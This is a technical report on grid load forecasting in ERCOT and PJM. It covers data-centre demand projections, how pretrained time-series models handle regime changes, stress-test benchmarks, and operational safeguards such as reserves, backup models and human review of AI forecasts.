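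Cobler reports that Vegas told state senators in late July to expect roughly 175 GW by 2032, which is less than half the April figure but about twice the record. Two projections for 2031 are lower. Klug, in *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections*, cites an ERCOT projection of 145 GW. The data company Yes Energy expects 117 GW, assuming that half of the projects backed by a contract or a utility officer's letter will never be built.

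The revised official forecast is now late. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection. In slides for the regulator, ERCOT (2026) recommends publishing no new forecast until its classifications of the projects are final. It issued provisional classifications on 3 September (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026), but its report on the audit isn't due until 10 December, so the revised forecast is unlikely to appear before then. Meanwhile, 17 data centres and cryptocurrency mines that had completed every other step can't switch on. Their combined peak demand over five years is 6,608 MW, and no model fitted to past load or past requests could have predicted their delay.

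### Who pays for each error

If the forecast is too high, utilities and generating companies may build unneeded transmission lines and power stations. ERCOT approved about $9 billion of transmission projects in December 2025, partly because of expected large loads, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. Customers pay for such lines even if the data centres are never built. If the forecast is too low, Texas may run short of power, and new plants take years to build.

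In day-ahead scheduling, a forecast that is too low is usually the more expensive error. This is less clear for a six-year forecast, because an operator can make a new data centre wait for a connection, but not households that are already connected. Supply may therefore limit the growth in demand. The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of new large loads seeking a connection to have no matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). If supply does limit growth, low demand in 2032 would not prove that the requests were false.

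The two errors also harm different people, which helps explain their positions. Patricia Zavala of the nonprofit PowerHouse Texas wants officials to treat the April forecast with caution and to keep data centres' costs off poorer households' bills, according to Texas Public Radio's *ERCOT says state's energy demand is growing* (2026). In the same report, the energy economist Ed Hirs takes the high number as a sign that the grid needs huge investment. The regulator's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, told senators that the state will need a balanced mix of power sources even without the data centres.

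EPSA also warns against building for demand that never arrives. It argues that its members risk private money, whereas a utility that owns a power station can charge the cost to customers who have no alternative. EPSA's members compete with those utilities, so it has an interest in making this argument, but it is right that the risk falls on different people. Utilities usually earn a regulated return on what they build, which may make them worry more about failing to report a real customer than about reporting one that never materialises.

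A filter that is too strict would hurt developers most. By late July, ERCOT had received 41 requests for exceptions to the Batch Zero rules. It doesn't plan to advance the 21 that sought to avoid the requirement for a completed connection study. Some of these requests could be for genuine projects, so a stricter test makes the list more reliable but can leave out real demand.

### Sites that switch off together

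Large sites also make next-day load harder to forecast. A cryptocurrency mine makes money only while electricity costs less than the coins it produces are worth, so it switches off when the price rises. Yes Energy counts more than 3 GW of such mines in Texas. A model that uses only weather data will forecast that load keeps rising on a hot evening, even as high prices lead the mines to shut down.

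When the model includes the price, a modest error in the price forecast can cause a large error in the load forecast. Suppose all 3 GW of the mines' load switches off at $100 per MWh. If the operator expects a price of $90 and it turns out to be $110, the load forecast will be wrong by 3 GW. For comparison, ERCOT (2026) aims to keep its average day-ahead error for net load, which is load minus wind and solar output, below 4 GW. That target includes errors from wind, sun and ordinary demand, so it doesn't isolate the effect of large sites, but a single wrong guess about the mines could cause an error three quarters that size.

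Data centres can also disconnect from the grid unintentionally. A short circuit on a transmission line lowers the voltage for a fraction of a second, and the equipment that protects the computers may switch them to backup power. Supply then exceeds demand, so the grid's frequency rises and the operator has to reduce generation quickly. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centre load in northern Virginia, on PJM's grid, disconnected after a line fault, and NERC investigated the incident.

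ERCOT has identified four groups of large sites in Texas that could together drop more than 3,200 MW of demand during a fault. No group exceeds ERCOT's risk threshold yet, but they could once every approved site runs at full capability. In July, the regulator approved rules that require large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances. A forecaster should treat such a disconnection as an outlier rather than a structural break, since the sites normally reconnect.

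ERCOT is also building a control-room tool for ordering some large sites to use less power. These cuts are easier to forecast than a mine's response to prices, because ERCOT orders them itself.

### When the forecast changes the load

Some customers react to the load forecast. Texas has long divided much of the cost of its transmission lines among large customers according to their load during the grid's 15 minutes of highest demand in each month from June to September. Nobody knows in advance when those 15 minutes will be, so companies watch the forecasts and cut their use on days that look likely to set the month's peak.

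Suppose tomorrow's load will be 90 GW unless customers cut back, and they cut 3 GW whenever the published forecast is 88 GW or more. If the operator publishes 90 GW, load is 87 GW and the forecast looks 3 GW too high. If the operator corrects for this and publishes 87 GW, nobody cuts back and load reaches 90 GW, so the forecast is 3 GW too low, which is the more dangerous error. However good the model is, no published forecast in this example can match the actual load, because load is 87 GW after any forecast of 88 GW or more and 90 GW after any lower one.

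A gradual response makes an accurate forecast possible. If customers cut by half of the amount by which the forecast F exceeds 86 GW, the operator needs to solve

F = 90 − 0.5 × (F − 86)

The solution is about 88.7 GW. To find it, the operator has to know how strongly customers respond, which changes as new sites connect. When the response is abrupt, it is safer to forecast the load without any reaction separately from the likely size of the cut. The operator can then also test its weather and demand models against the load without any reaction, calculated by adding an estimate of the cut back to the metered load, as PJM did for Elliott.

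### PJM, NERC and the House bill

PJM faces the same problem with its long-term forecast. PJM starts with a statistical forecast of ordinary demand and adjusts it for large new customers that utilities report. The Ohio utility in EPSA's example is on PJM's grid, so the financial commitments it requires can remove weak projects before they reach PJM's figures. Claims about new supply need similar scrutiny, because announced power stations can also be late or never get built. EPSA says competitive generators have announced more than 43 GW of potential new supply in PJM's area since mid-2024.

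NERC's annual assessment of long-term reliability uses operators' forecasts, so it depends on how each operator treats the requests. For this year's preliminary data, ERCOT (2026) used a placeholder that combined the new base forecast with the large loads from its adjusted 2025 forecast. ERCOT planned to replace the placeholder with the official Batch Zero figure in the second half of September, but the governor's audit has since delayed that figure.

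Congress is considering more consistent forecasting methods. On 15 September 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Load Forecasting Enhancement Act, H.R. 9332, introduced by the Ohio Republican Troy Balderson, after a committee approved it by 47 votes to 0. The bill now needs the Senate's approval. Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026) reports that the bill would require FERC to set up regional boards to develop best practices for demand forecasts, including how to account for large new users. CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* reports that the House also passed a separate bill, by 417 votes to 3, on who should pay for data centres' infrastructure.

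FERC has little authority over ERCOT, so the forecasting bill may matter more to PJM than to Texas. Common rules could help utilities within a region spot when a developer has asked two of them to connect the same project. A project proposed in both Ohio and Texas would still be counted twice unless the regions also compare their lists of requests.

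## Pretrained time-series models under regime change

The load models in the earlier cases learned from the history of the grid they served, so a break left their parameters out of date. Developers train a time-series foundation model on a large collection of other series, and forecasters then apply it to a new one, often zero-shot. Such a model infers the grid's average load from recent data each time it makes a forecast, rather than storing an estimate that a lockdown could make obsolete. After a break, those data mix the old and new regimes, and the forecast depends on how the model weights each.

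### From a context window to a forecast

The model receives a stretch of recent data called its context window. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The model cuts the window into patches of, say, 32 time steps and turns each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. During pretraining, it often has to fill in hidden stretches of a series, and its parameters change until it does this well on many kinds of data. When forecasting, the model keeps its parameters fixed and uses the patches to output several quantiles for each future hour, which also provide prediction intervals. Some models also accept covariates, such as weather forecasts and holidays.

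Amazon's Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters and accepts up to 8,192 time steps of input, or 341 days of hourly load. Google's TimesFM 2.5 accepts twice as many. Both are transformers, which use attention to weight each part of the input. Suppose the input contains two ordinary days with an average load of 50 GW and one lockdown day with 45 GW. Weighting the three days equally gives a forecast of 48.3 GW, and giving the lockdown day 80% of the weight lowers it to 46 GW.

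These models may be able to adapt without retraining because those weights depend on the contents of the window. The weights can change as soon as the first lockdown data arrive, and no one has to detect the break or choose an estimation window. A model pretrained on data with many sudden drops may also have learned that the days after a drop usually resemble the latest day more than the previous month.

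Nothing forces a pretrained model to give less weight to data from before a regime change. In most series, a single low day is followed by a return to normal, so a model that has learned this will forecast a recovery after a lockdown begins. A long context window helps the model recognise weekly and yearly patterns, but it also includes more data from the old regime. With 341 days of context, a week of lockdown makes up only 2% of the data.

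### What instance normalisation absorbs

Neural networks often handle differences in level with instance normalisation. The best-known version is RevIN, short for reversible instance normalisation, which Wood, Zohren and Roberts (2026), in *DeRegiME*, use in all the neural networks they compare. It subtracts the window's mean m from every value x and divides by the window's standard deviation s:

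z = (x − m) / s

The network forecasts the next value of z, and RevIN converts the result back:

forecast = m + s × (forecast of z)

RevIN also has a learned scale and offset, which don't affect the argument here. The original Chronos rescales each series in a similar way.

Suppose load alternates between 45 GW at night and 55 GW by day, and a lockdown lowers both by 5 GW. The window holds two nights and two days, and the network has learned to forecast −1 for a night and +1 for a day.

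| Timing of the shift | Window (GW) | Mean | Standard deviation | Forecast (GW) | Actual load (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shift | 45, 55, 45, 55 | 50 | 5 | 45, 55 | 45, 55 |
| Before the window | 40, 50, 40, 50 | 45 | 5 | 40, 50 | 40, 50 |
| Halfway through | 45, 55, 40, 50 | 47.5 | 5.6 | 41.9, 53.1 | 40, 50 |
| After the window | 45, 55, 45, 55 | 50 | 5 | 45, 55 | 40, 50 |

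RevIN fully corrects for a shift that happened before the window began, because the network receives the same numbers as before the lockdown. If the shift comes halfway through the window, the forecasts are 2.5 GW too high on average, and the jump also inflates the standard deviation, which exaggerates the difference between night and day. If the shift comes after the window, the full error of 5 GW remains.

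A better network could also do well in the third case. The last two values are still lower than the first two after normalisation, and a network that copied the last two would correctly forecast 40 and 50 GW. RevIN supplies only a baseline, and the network has to learn when to depart from it. If the network relies on the window's mean alone, a one-week window leaves 2.9 GW of the shift uncorrected after three days and none after seven, while a 341-day window still leaves 4.9 GW after seven days.

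Normalisation doesn't correct a relation shift, because rescaling load and temperature separately gives the network no information that each degree of cold now adds less demand. It also doesn't remove covariate shift. If the temperature over the past week averaged 5 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C, a forecast of −15 °C becomes a normalised value of −6.7, which may never have appeared in the network's training data.

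RevIN can also adjust to a change in volatility, but only as fast as the window's standard deviation rises. Wood and colleagues' own model instead learns several noise regimes from the training data, such as calm and turbulent, and gives each a probability at every forecast horizon. In tests on ten datasets, Wood and colleagues report that the model's forecast distribution scored 20.3% better than that of the best alternative with the same underlying network, although the squared error fell by only 4.7%. They train the model separately on each dataset, so, like Markov switching, it is best suited to turbulence that resembles an earlier episode.

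### Adapting during use, and a leak in the tests

Test-time adaptation changes part of a model while it is in use. A simple version freezes the pretrained network and corrects its forecasts using an exponentially smoothed average of its recent errors. Less smoothing makes the correction respond faster but also makes it noisier. More elaborate versions also adjust the inputs or some of the network's internal parameters, so they can correct more kinds of change but have more ways to fit noise.

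A fair test of such methods must use each outcome only after it would have become known. If a model forecasts the next 24 hours at 8 a.m. on Monday, the operator will not know all 24 outcomes until 8 a.m. on Tuesday. Some tests of online learning update the model with all 24 outcomes at once and then move on to 9 a.m. on Monday. The model has then already been trained on 23 of the 24 hours in its next forecast. If a lockdown begins at noon, the model's training data at 9 a.m. already include the fall in load that follows.

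Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025) drew attention to this leak in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* and proposed scoring models only on time steps they have not yet trained on. The leak makes adaptation look most valuable just after a break, when knowing the outcomes early helps most. It can't occur if the model forecasts only one step ahead, so the forecast horizon is worth checking in any online learning result, including those for continual learning during Melbourne's lockdowns.

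### What a transformer can compute about a break

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, ask whether a transformer with fixed parameters could in principle handle a break inside its window. In their setting, an outcome depends linearly on some inputs, and the coefficients change once, at an unknown date. The best forecast in terms of squared error is then a weighted average over the possible break dates:

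forecast = Σ (probability of break date k) × (forecast from the data since k)

If a break on Monday has a probability of 80% and implies a load of 45 GW, and a break on the previous Friday has a probability of 20% and implies 48 GW, the forecast is the weighted average, 45.6 GW. Each new observation changes the probabilities. After a large break, nearly all the probability soon falls on the true date, so the forecast relies almost entirely on data from after it.

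Dudley and colleagues prove that for any tolerance, however small, there is a transformer whose output stays within that tolerance of this average, provided the inputs and outcomes are bounded. Their proof builds one:

1. The first layer computes running averages of the products that a regression needs, and multiplies them by the number of observations to get running totals.
2. The second layer looks up the total at each possible break date and subtracts it from the latest total. This leaves the total since that date.
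3. The remaining layers turn these totals into a forecast and a probability for each date, and compute the weighted average.

The second step uses one attention head, a unit that looks up information elsewhere in the window, for each possible date of the break. If the date is known, the model needs one head. If the break is known only to have come between observations 10 and 20, it needs 11. With no information about the date and a week of hourly data, it could need as many as 167. These numbers apply to this construction, and the proof doesn't rule out a smaller model that does the same job. It also doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a model.

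The researchers therefore trained small transformers on artificial series of 30 observations and tested them on 5,000 new series with a break after the 12th observation. At the break, the errors of models that weren't given the date in advance were almost ten times those of a model with no data on the new regime. A model given the date one step later recovered immediately, while the others needed several more observations. The models came close to the best possible forecast for the information they had. But every break in training fell between observations 10 and 20, so even the model with no information about the date had in effect learned when to expect one, an advantage that a grid operator's model doesn't have in forecasting the next lockdown.

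For real data, Dudley and colleagues used existing foundation models of the TabPFN family and added the distance to a known event as an input. The first test used Thai disease records from 1980 to 2021, cut into 30-step episodes around changes in government policy. For forecasts made shortly before a change, this input reduced the mean absolute error over the next three steps by about 25%. The advantage faded once the models had seen data from the new regime. All versions of the model were also told whether the policy was expected to raise or lower cases, so the 25% reduction is the benefit of adding the date to a model that already has the expected direction.

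The second test added the distance to the nearest US Federal Reserve interest-rate announcement, which also lowered the average error. The paper calls this test volatility forecasting, but the model predicted the next day's federal funds rate and S&P 500 index, and a scheduled announcement often changes neither by much. The disease result is more relevant to a grid. It suggests that an operator who knows when a lockdown will start could give a pretrained model the date as a covariate, much as a structural model uses a lockdown variable. The model would still need examples of similar events in its context to judge the size of the effect.

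### Load forecasts with good and bad weather inputs

Three benchmarks from 2026 test foundation models on energy data. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) uses four foundation models and four neural networks trained only on local data to forecast load a day ahead for New England, California and an unnamed North American utility.

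When the models received only past data, Chronos-2 was the most accurate on all three grids. Its zero-shot MAPE was between 2.7% and 3.4%, and fine-tuning on the local data lowered this by about 0.2 percentage points. The best locally trained network, TimesNet, had errors of 3.1% to 4.0%.

The researchers then added future values of inputs such as temperature, first exact and then with random noise. A noise level of 1 equals the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of the input. For New England, the MAPE was:

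| Future inputs | Chronos-2, zero-shot | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | TimesNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.44% | 3.23% | 4.02% |
| Exact | 1.92% | 1.67% | 1.91% |
| Noise level 0.5 | 2.21% | 1.94% | 1.98% |
| Noise level 1 | 2.80% | 2.46% | 2.19% |
| Noise level 5 | 9.14% | 7.29% | 5.17% |

With exact inputs, the fine-tuned Chronos-2 beats TimesNet, and the zero-shot version matches it. At a noise level of 1, TimesNet beats both on all three grids. At level 5, the zero-shot version's error is more than two and a half times its error with no future inputs, so an operator with a weather forecast that bad would have done better to withhold it from the model. Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that TimesNet is less affected by noise because it works with the main cycles in the data, but they didn't test this.

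Noise level 5 is extreme, and the noise is independent from hour to hour, whereas errors in real weather forecasts often have the same sign for a day or more. The test therefore shows how heavily a model relies on its inputs, but not how it would have performed in Winter Storm Elliott. The paper also identifies no structural break in the test periods, which the data split suggests are roughly 2019 for New England, 1991 for the utility and 2025 for California. The New England data end just before the pandemic.

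### The Texas and FETS benchmarks

Zero-shot models did much worse in Texas. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) tested five of them on day-ahead load in ERCOT's zones. The models' average errors ranged from 7.8% to 12.3% of peak load, which Za'ter and Hodge consider far too high for grid operation. Fine-tuning on data from 2017 reduced the errors to between 2.8% and 3.1%, slightly better than transformers trained from scratch (3.1% to 3.2%) and clearly better than two older types of neural network (3.6% and 3.8%).

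The short context window probably explains much of the poor zero-shot result. The researchers limited it to twice the forecast horizon, or two days for a day-ahead forecast, so the input for a Monday forecast did not include the previous Monday. The model with the largest error accepted only 256 five-minute steps, less than one day. Kaljevic and colleagues gave their foundation models at least 256 hours of context. The Texas models were also older versions and received no weather data in this test.

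The fine-tuning results are more useful for judging recovery from a break, because a forecaster has little new data after one. With 20% of the 2017 data, about ten weeks, the foundation models had errors of 5.1% to 5.3%, compared with 6.4% to 6.8% for the transformers trained from scratch and 8.4% to 9.2% for the older networks. Za'ter and Hodge write that foundation models often do better with 20% of the data than the older networks do with all of it. Their load figures don't support this, since the lowest foundation-model error with 20% of the data was 5.1%, while an older network reached 3.8% with all of it. The ten weeks came from an ordinary year, and the study identifies no break in the test data, which are from 2018, more than two years before Winter Storm Uri.

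The FETS benchmark is the broadest of the three, with 54 series that include load, prices, solar output and car charging. Its main score is the typical error divided by the average size of the series. The median score was 0.472 for Chronos-2 with covariates, 0.611 for XGBoost and 0.696 for a random forest, although the last two had trained on each series' full history. These figures are high because the benchmark includes very erratic series, such as single-household load. Covariates did not significantly improve Chronos-2's accuracy.

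Obermeier and colleagues used weather forecasts that would have been available at the time, so their result helps balance that of the noise test. They also report that foundation models need less maintenance, but cite an earlier study of electricity prices in five European markets in which models trained for the task beat every foundation model tested zero-shot.

FETS didn't choose its test periods to include a break. Each has 4,500 time steps, about 47 days for most series and 16 days for the Californian ones. Some could contain an abrupt change by chance, but FETS doesn't report results for breaks separately. FETS also did not retrain the tree models during the test. This reduces their accuracy only slightly over 47 ordinary days, but after a break it could make them much less accurate. The comparison would then exaggerate the foundation models' advantage over a model that an operator refits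 every week.

### TS-Fault and false regime changes

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, put the disruption into the test deliberately. They take a real series, damage the 336 time steps that the model receives, and score its forecast of the next 96. Every forecast has a twin made from the undamaged history. The study covers 21 models, six datasets and five levels of severity, with four kinds of fault:

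- **Time-warped shock:** a brief spike or dip that also appears at the wrong time.
- **Dependency fracture:** variables that normally move together respond to a shared event with the wrong delay, strength or direction.
- **Regime transition with missing data:** the trend, cycle and volatility change, and blocks of data go missing around the change.
- **Cascading sensor failure:** one faulty sensor distorts the readings of others that depend on it.

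The software places each fault where it should do the most harm, for example near a change point or in a stretch of data that strongly affects a reference model's forecast.

The first two faults raised the median squared error by at most 18% for any model. The other two often multiplied it by hundreds. All 884 cases in which the error grew at least tenfold came from these two. Results for some of the models, averaged over all four faults, were:

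| Model | Squared error, clean history | Squared error, damaged history | Average ratio | Rank by median increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-BEATS | 0.45 | 21.6 | 55 | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.52 | 162.7 | 555 | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.53 | 83.2 | 272 | 21 |
| Chronos | 0.61 | 165.6 | 513 | 17 |
| Moirai | 0.68 | 153.1 | 366 | 10 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.1 | 2 |
| TCN | 0.87 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1 |
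| Copy of the last value | 1.24 | 129.5 | 106 | 4 |

Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Zhao and colleagues describe the three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, as the most accurate and the most fragile, but their results only partly support this. Only TimesFM, in second place, was near the top on clean data, while Chronos came 11th and Moirai 13th. The three models have the worst average ratios, but they rank 10th, 17th and 18th by the median increase, which the researchers consider the fairer measure of typical robustness.

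The design also limits what we can conclude from the results about regime change. The faults alter only the history, not the future the model has to forecast. In the third kind of fault, the new regime lasts until the end of the window and vanishes when the forecast begins. Suppose load in the window falls from 50 to 45 GW. The right forecast is 50 GW in TS-Fault, because the fall was false, but 45 GW in a lockdown. A model that adapts quickly therefore does badly on TS-Fault and well in a lockdown.

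The LSTM's error barely changed at any fault severity, perhaps because its forecasts depend little on the level of recent data. This helps when a sensor fails, but after a real level shift the same model could keep forecasting the old level for months. Many of the false shifts must also have been about ten times the usual error, since copying the last value gave a typical error of 1.1 on clean data and 11.4 on damaged data. Control-room software would probably flag a jump that large as a faulty reading before any model used it.

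An operator would need to test a model on both a shift that vanishes and one that lasts. If the input windows in the two tests are identical, no model can pass both from the load series alone. A model would need other information, such as readings from a second meter or news of a lockdown.

### The argument over stress tests

In a position paper, Zhao and colleagues argued for building bad events into forecasting tests, and TS-Fault puts this into practice. They also argued that testers should vary the change in the system separately from the loss of data about it. TS-Fault's published results don't separate the two, because each severity level makes both worse at once.

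Developers train time-series foundation models on huge collections of public data that outsiders can't fully check, and these may include the series later used to test the models. A model pretrained on French load data for 2020 could forecast load during the March lockdown well because it had memorized the data. Kaljevic and colleagues found none of their three datasets in the developers' published lists of training data, but this rules out overlap only if the lists are complete. Keeping test data private helps only until someone releases them.

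The position paper proposes creating the disruption at test time, so that even a model that has seen the original series hasn't seen this version of it. TS-Fault, however, leaves the future values unchanged. A model that had memorised the series could still recall the right answer, though the foundation models' poor scores suggest that this didn't help them much. Changing the future values as well would prevent such recall. TS-Arena, a live forecasting platform that Obermeier and colleagues describe, avoids the problem by recording forecasts before the outcomes exist, but a live test can't measure how models perform in a crisis until the next one occurs.

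One of the three objections Zhao and colleagues answer in the position paper is that larger models, given more data, will eventually learn from enough storms and lockdowns to forecast the next ones. They reply that the dangerous events are those unlike anything in the data, and that a good score on past crises doesn't show whether a model understood them or memorised them. Dudley and colleagues' experiments give the objection some support, since their models handled breaks that were not in the training data, but those breaks were of the same kind as the ones in training.

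Real failures are too rare to test a model thoroughly, so invented disasters are useful even though they are less realistic, provided they have the right structure. Developers of self-driving cars already test with constructed scenarios. This is a good defence of the method in general, but each scenario still has to be justified individually. TS-Fault's sudden return to normal, for example, is a poor imitation of a lockdown.

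The last objection is that once the scenarios are public, developers will tune their models to pass them. Zhao and colleagues propose publishing the types of event but testing on unpublished combinations, such as a demand surge with failing sensors. They add that developers also tune models to ordinary benchmarks, where the tuning is harder to notice. Unpublished combinations make tuning harder, but a developer who knows that every false shift ends when the forecast begins can still train a model to ignore recent shifts, and that model would fail in the next lockdown.

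## Safeguards and legal duties for forecasts in operation

No method in the earlier cases, pretrained or not, could foresee a break using only past load data. Grid operators therefore need safeguards that work while the forecast is still wrong. The most basic is operating reserve, which fails when forecast errors exceed what the operator planned for.

### How a forecast error becomes a shortage

Suppose a grid's forecast errors follow a normal distribution, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 GW. To cover load up to the 99th percentile of these errors, the operator needs a reserve of

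R = 2.33 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16 GW

Load then exceeds the forecast plus the reserve 1% of the time, or about a quarter of an hour a day on average. Now a regime change makes the forecasts 2 GW too low. The average error alone is 0.84 GW larger than the reserve, and the chance of exceeding the reserve rises to 95%, or nearly 23 hours a day. Smaller changes also matter:

| Change in the errors | Chance of exceeding 1.16 GW | Reserve needed for 1% |
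| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 1.16 GW |
| Forecasts 0.5 GW too low | 9% | 1.66 GW |
| Standard deviation doubles to 1 GW | 12% | 2.33 GW |
| Forecasts 1 GW too low | 37% | 2.16 GW |
| Forecasts 2 GW too low | 95% | 3.16 GW |

When a shortfall exceeds the reserve, grid operators can still import power, cut exports and ask customers to use less, as PJM did during Winter Storm Elliott. They disconnect customers only when those options run out.

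A 2017 EU regulation on transmission system operation also applies the 99% standard. It requires operators to hold enough reserve to cover past imbalances between supply and demand 99% of the time, in each direction, based on at least a full year of records. A month after a lockdown begins, at least eleven twelfths of those records predate it. Even without a regime change, the estimate is rough because a year of daily peaks contains only three or four errors above the 99th percentile.

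Operators also have to combine several sources of error. If wind forecasts have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.6 GW, the combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.78 GW, and the reserve is 1.8 GW. If the two errors always rise and fall together, the standard deviations add up to 1.1 GW and the reserve has to be 2.6 GW. High demand and failed power stations tend to coincide in a cold storm, so a reserve that assumes independent errors is too small in those conditions.

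North American operators size much of their reserve under NERC's standard BAL-002, which requires enough to replace the largest single loss of supply, such as a big power station. If they have already used up that reserve because a demand forecast was too low, they have none left to cover the next failure.

### Reserve that grows with uncertainty

Instead of holding a fixed amount, an operator can set the reserve for each hour from a forecast of the whole distribution of load:

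reserve = 99th percentile of forecast load − scheduled load

A reserve sized from prediction intervals is small on a mild weekday and larger ahead of an unusual storm. PJM considered extra reserves of this kind in its review after Winter Storm Elliott. In the European price crisis, however, prediction intervals widened only after prices had already moved outside them.

Disagreement between models can give an earlier warning. On the invented grid, forecasts from the linear regression, the two neural networks and the tree ensemble ranged from 59.5 to 60 GW for a night at −5 °C, and from 59.5 to 70 GW for a night at −15 °C. All the forecasts for the colder night were far below the actual 80 GW, but their spread had grown from 0.5 to 10.5 GW. The operator could have seen the wider spread as soon as the weather forecast arrived, in time to start slow power stations.

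Disagreement between the models gives no warning on the first day of a lockdown. They were all trained on the same ordinary weekdays, so their forecasts are close together and all 5 GW too high. Holding more reserve costs money every day, so operators want a rule that raises it only when there is a reason.

### Alarms, backup models and agreed triggers

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on monitoring. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, wrote it with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance covers alarms on a model's outputs that use statistical process control, the family of methods that includes CUSUM.

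CISA also warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and it advises comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events. As a rough example, suppose a grid has two real breaks in ten years. A CUSUM alarm with a threshold of 5 would produce about eight false alarms in that time, so one alarm in five would be real. Monitoring each hour of the day separately would produce about 180 false alarms. A real break would probably set off many of the 24 alarms within a few days, so requiring several at once would remove most of the false ones.

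Software that monitors a model's inputs can give a warning before any forecast error occurs. For example, if the coldest temperature in the training data is −5 °C and tomorrow's forecast is −15 °C, the software can flag that the model is about to extrapolate. This check would have been useful for Winter Storm Elliott, but it can't detect a relation shift, because the temperatures then look normal.

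An alarm is useful only if staff have a better forecast to switch to. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which an operator goes back to a system without AI. The simplest backup for load forecasting reuses the load from the same hour of the previous week. In the Melbourne buildings, this method was less accurate than the frozen models before the lockdown but more accurate during it. In a winter storm, its forecast would be far too low. If the temperature on the invented grid was 5 °C a week earlier, it would forecast 50 GW for the night at −15 °C. An operator therefore needs different backups for different kinds of change, such as a regression on temperature for record cold and a quickly adapting model for a lockdown.

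Backups can also share weaknesses with the main model or have their own. ERCOT's backup in December 2022, for example, relied on a single weather provider.

Staff can lose hours deciding whether to switch to a backup model, so it helps to agree on the trigger in advance. The trigger should depend on whether the backup's forecast is higher or lower than the main model's. In the earlier example, each missing MWh costs $90 more than a perfect schedule and each surplus MWh costs $10 more. Suppose the main model forecasts 50 GW, the backup forecasts 55 GW, and one of them is right. Scheduling 50 GW costs an extra $450,000 per hour if load is 55 GW, while scheduling 55 GW costs an extra $50,000 per hour if load is 50 GW. The operator should therefore schedule 55 GW as soon as there is more than a 10% chance that the backup is right. If the backup gave the lower forecast, the operator should switch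 to it only if it was at least 90% likely to be right.

A trigger based on recent errors has the same delay as any other alarm. If the backup must do better for seven days before the system switches to it, a two-day storm will be over before the switch happens.

### How well human correction works

Human correction is the only safeguard that can use information no model has, such as a news report that schools will close on Monday. Most of the evidence on how well it works comes from business. In 2009, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, comparing the computer's forecasts and the staff's adjusted forecasts with actual sales. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often made it worse. Upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones, which the researchers attributed to optimism about sales.

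Large adjustments probably did better because staff made them for a specific reason. That favours a rule that staff adjust the forecast only when they can name the cause and expect a large effect. The result on upward adjustments may not apply to grids, because a grid forecaster has no sales target and good reason to fear a shortage.

In PJM's figures from Elliott, the staff's last adjustments improved the forecast for 23 December and worsened the one for 24 December, leaving the average error at 6.9%. Two days are too few to show whether the staff's adjustments usually help. An operator that stores every forecast before and after adjustment can calculate this for its whole history, as the four companies could.

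Staff also get little practice with the events that matter most, because a forecaster may see only one or two storms like Elliott in a career. Good automatic forecasts make this worse, since people who rarely need to correct them lose the ability to do so. CISA lists this loss of skill among the risks of AI and sees human involvement partly as a way to keep staff trained for emergencies.

### Controlled retraining

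Refitting is the standard remedy for an outdated model, but each refit can introduce new errors. A controlled process might work as follows:

1. An analyst fits a new version of the model and keeps the old one.
2. Both versions forecast side by side for a few weeks, while the operator schedules only on the old one.
3. The analyst runs the new version on difficult past days, such as holidays, cold spells and the 2020 lockdown.
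4. A named person approves the change, and the old version stays available.

ERCOT's 2022 upgrade shows why the third step should include past holidays. The new version subtracted the holiday effect twice, and rerunning the previous Christmas would very likely have revealed the error. CISA similarly advises operators to test AI on separate systems before using it in production.

The process is too slow just after a break. When a lockdown has made forecasts 5 GW too high, side-by-side testing prolongs the bad schedules by a few weeks. One solution is to let forecasters make small, reversible repairs immediately, such as an intercept correction, and reserve the full process for refits and new software. The analyst also has to check the new data, because a model fitted to metered load from a blackout or a faulty sensor can learn the wrong relation.

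Adaptive models complicate this because they change their own parameters every day and nobody approves each change. The operator can limit the size of these changes. If the level on the invented grid can change by at most 0.5 GW a day, one faulty reading does little damage, but the model needs ten days to adjust to a lockdown that cuts demand by 5 GW. EDF's researchers got their best single-model results in March 2020 by allowing the filter a large jump. The operator can keep both options by letting staff lift the limit in a declared emergency, but someone then has to recognise the emergency.

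### Advice and automatic control

Grid operators describe most of their machine learning as advisory. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents it as decision support that gives control-room staff insights and recommendations so they can decide faster. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM's engineers conclude that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" and set out five needs that a company must meet to keep AI working in the long term.

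CISA distinguishes passive systems, whose recommendations staff can review, from active systems that directly influence control. It urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before anyone notices. It recommends limiting AI's active control of infrastructure unless a person is involved, and requiring staff to step in at certain points, such as when a safety threshold is crossed.

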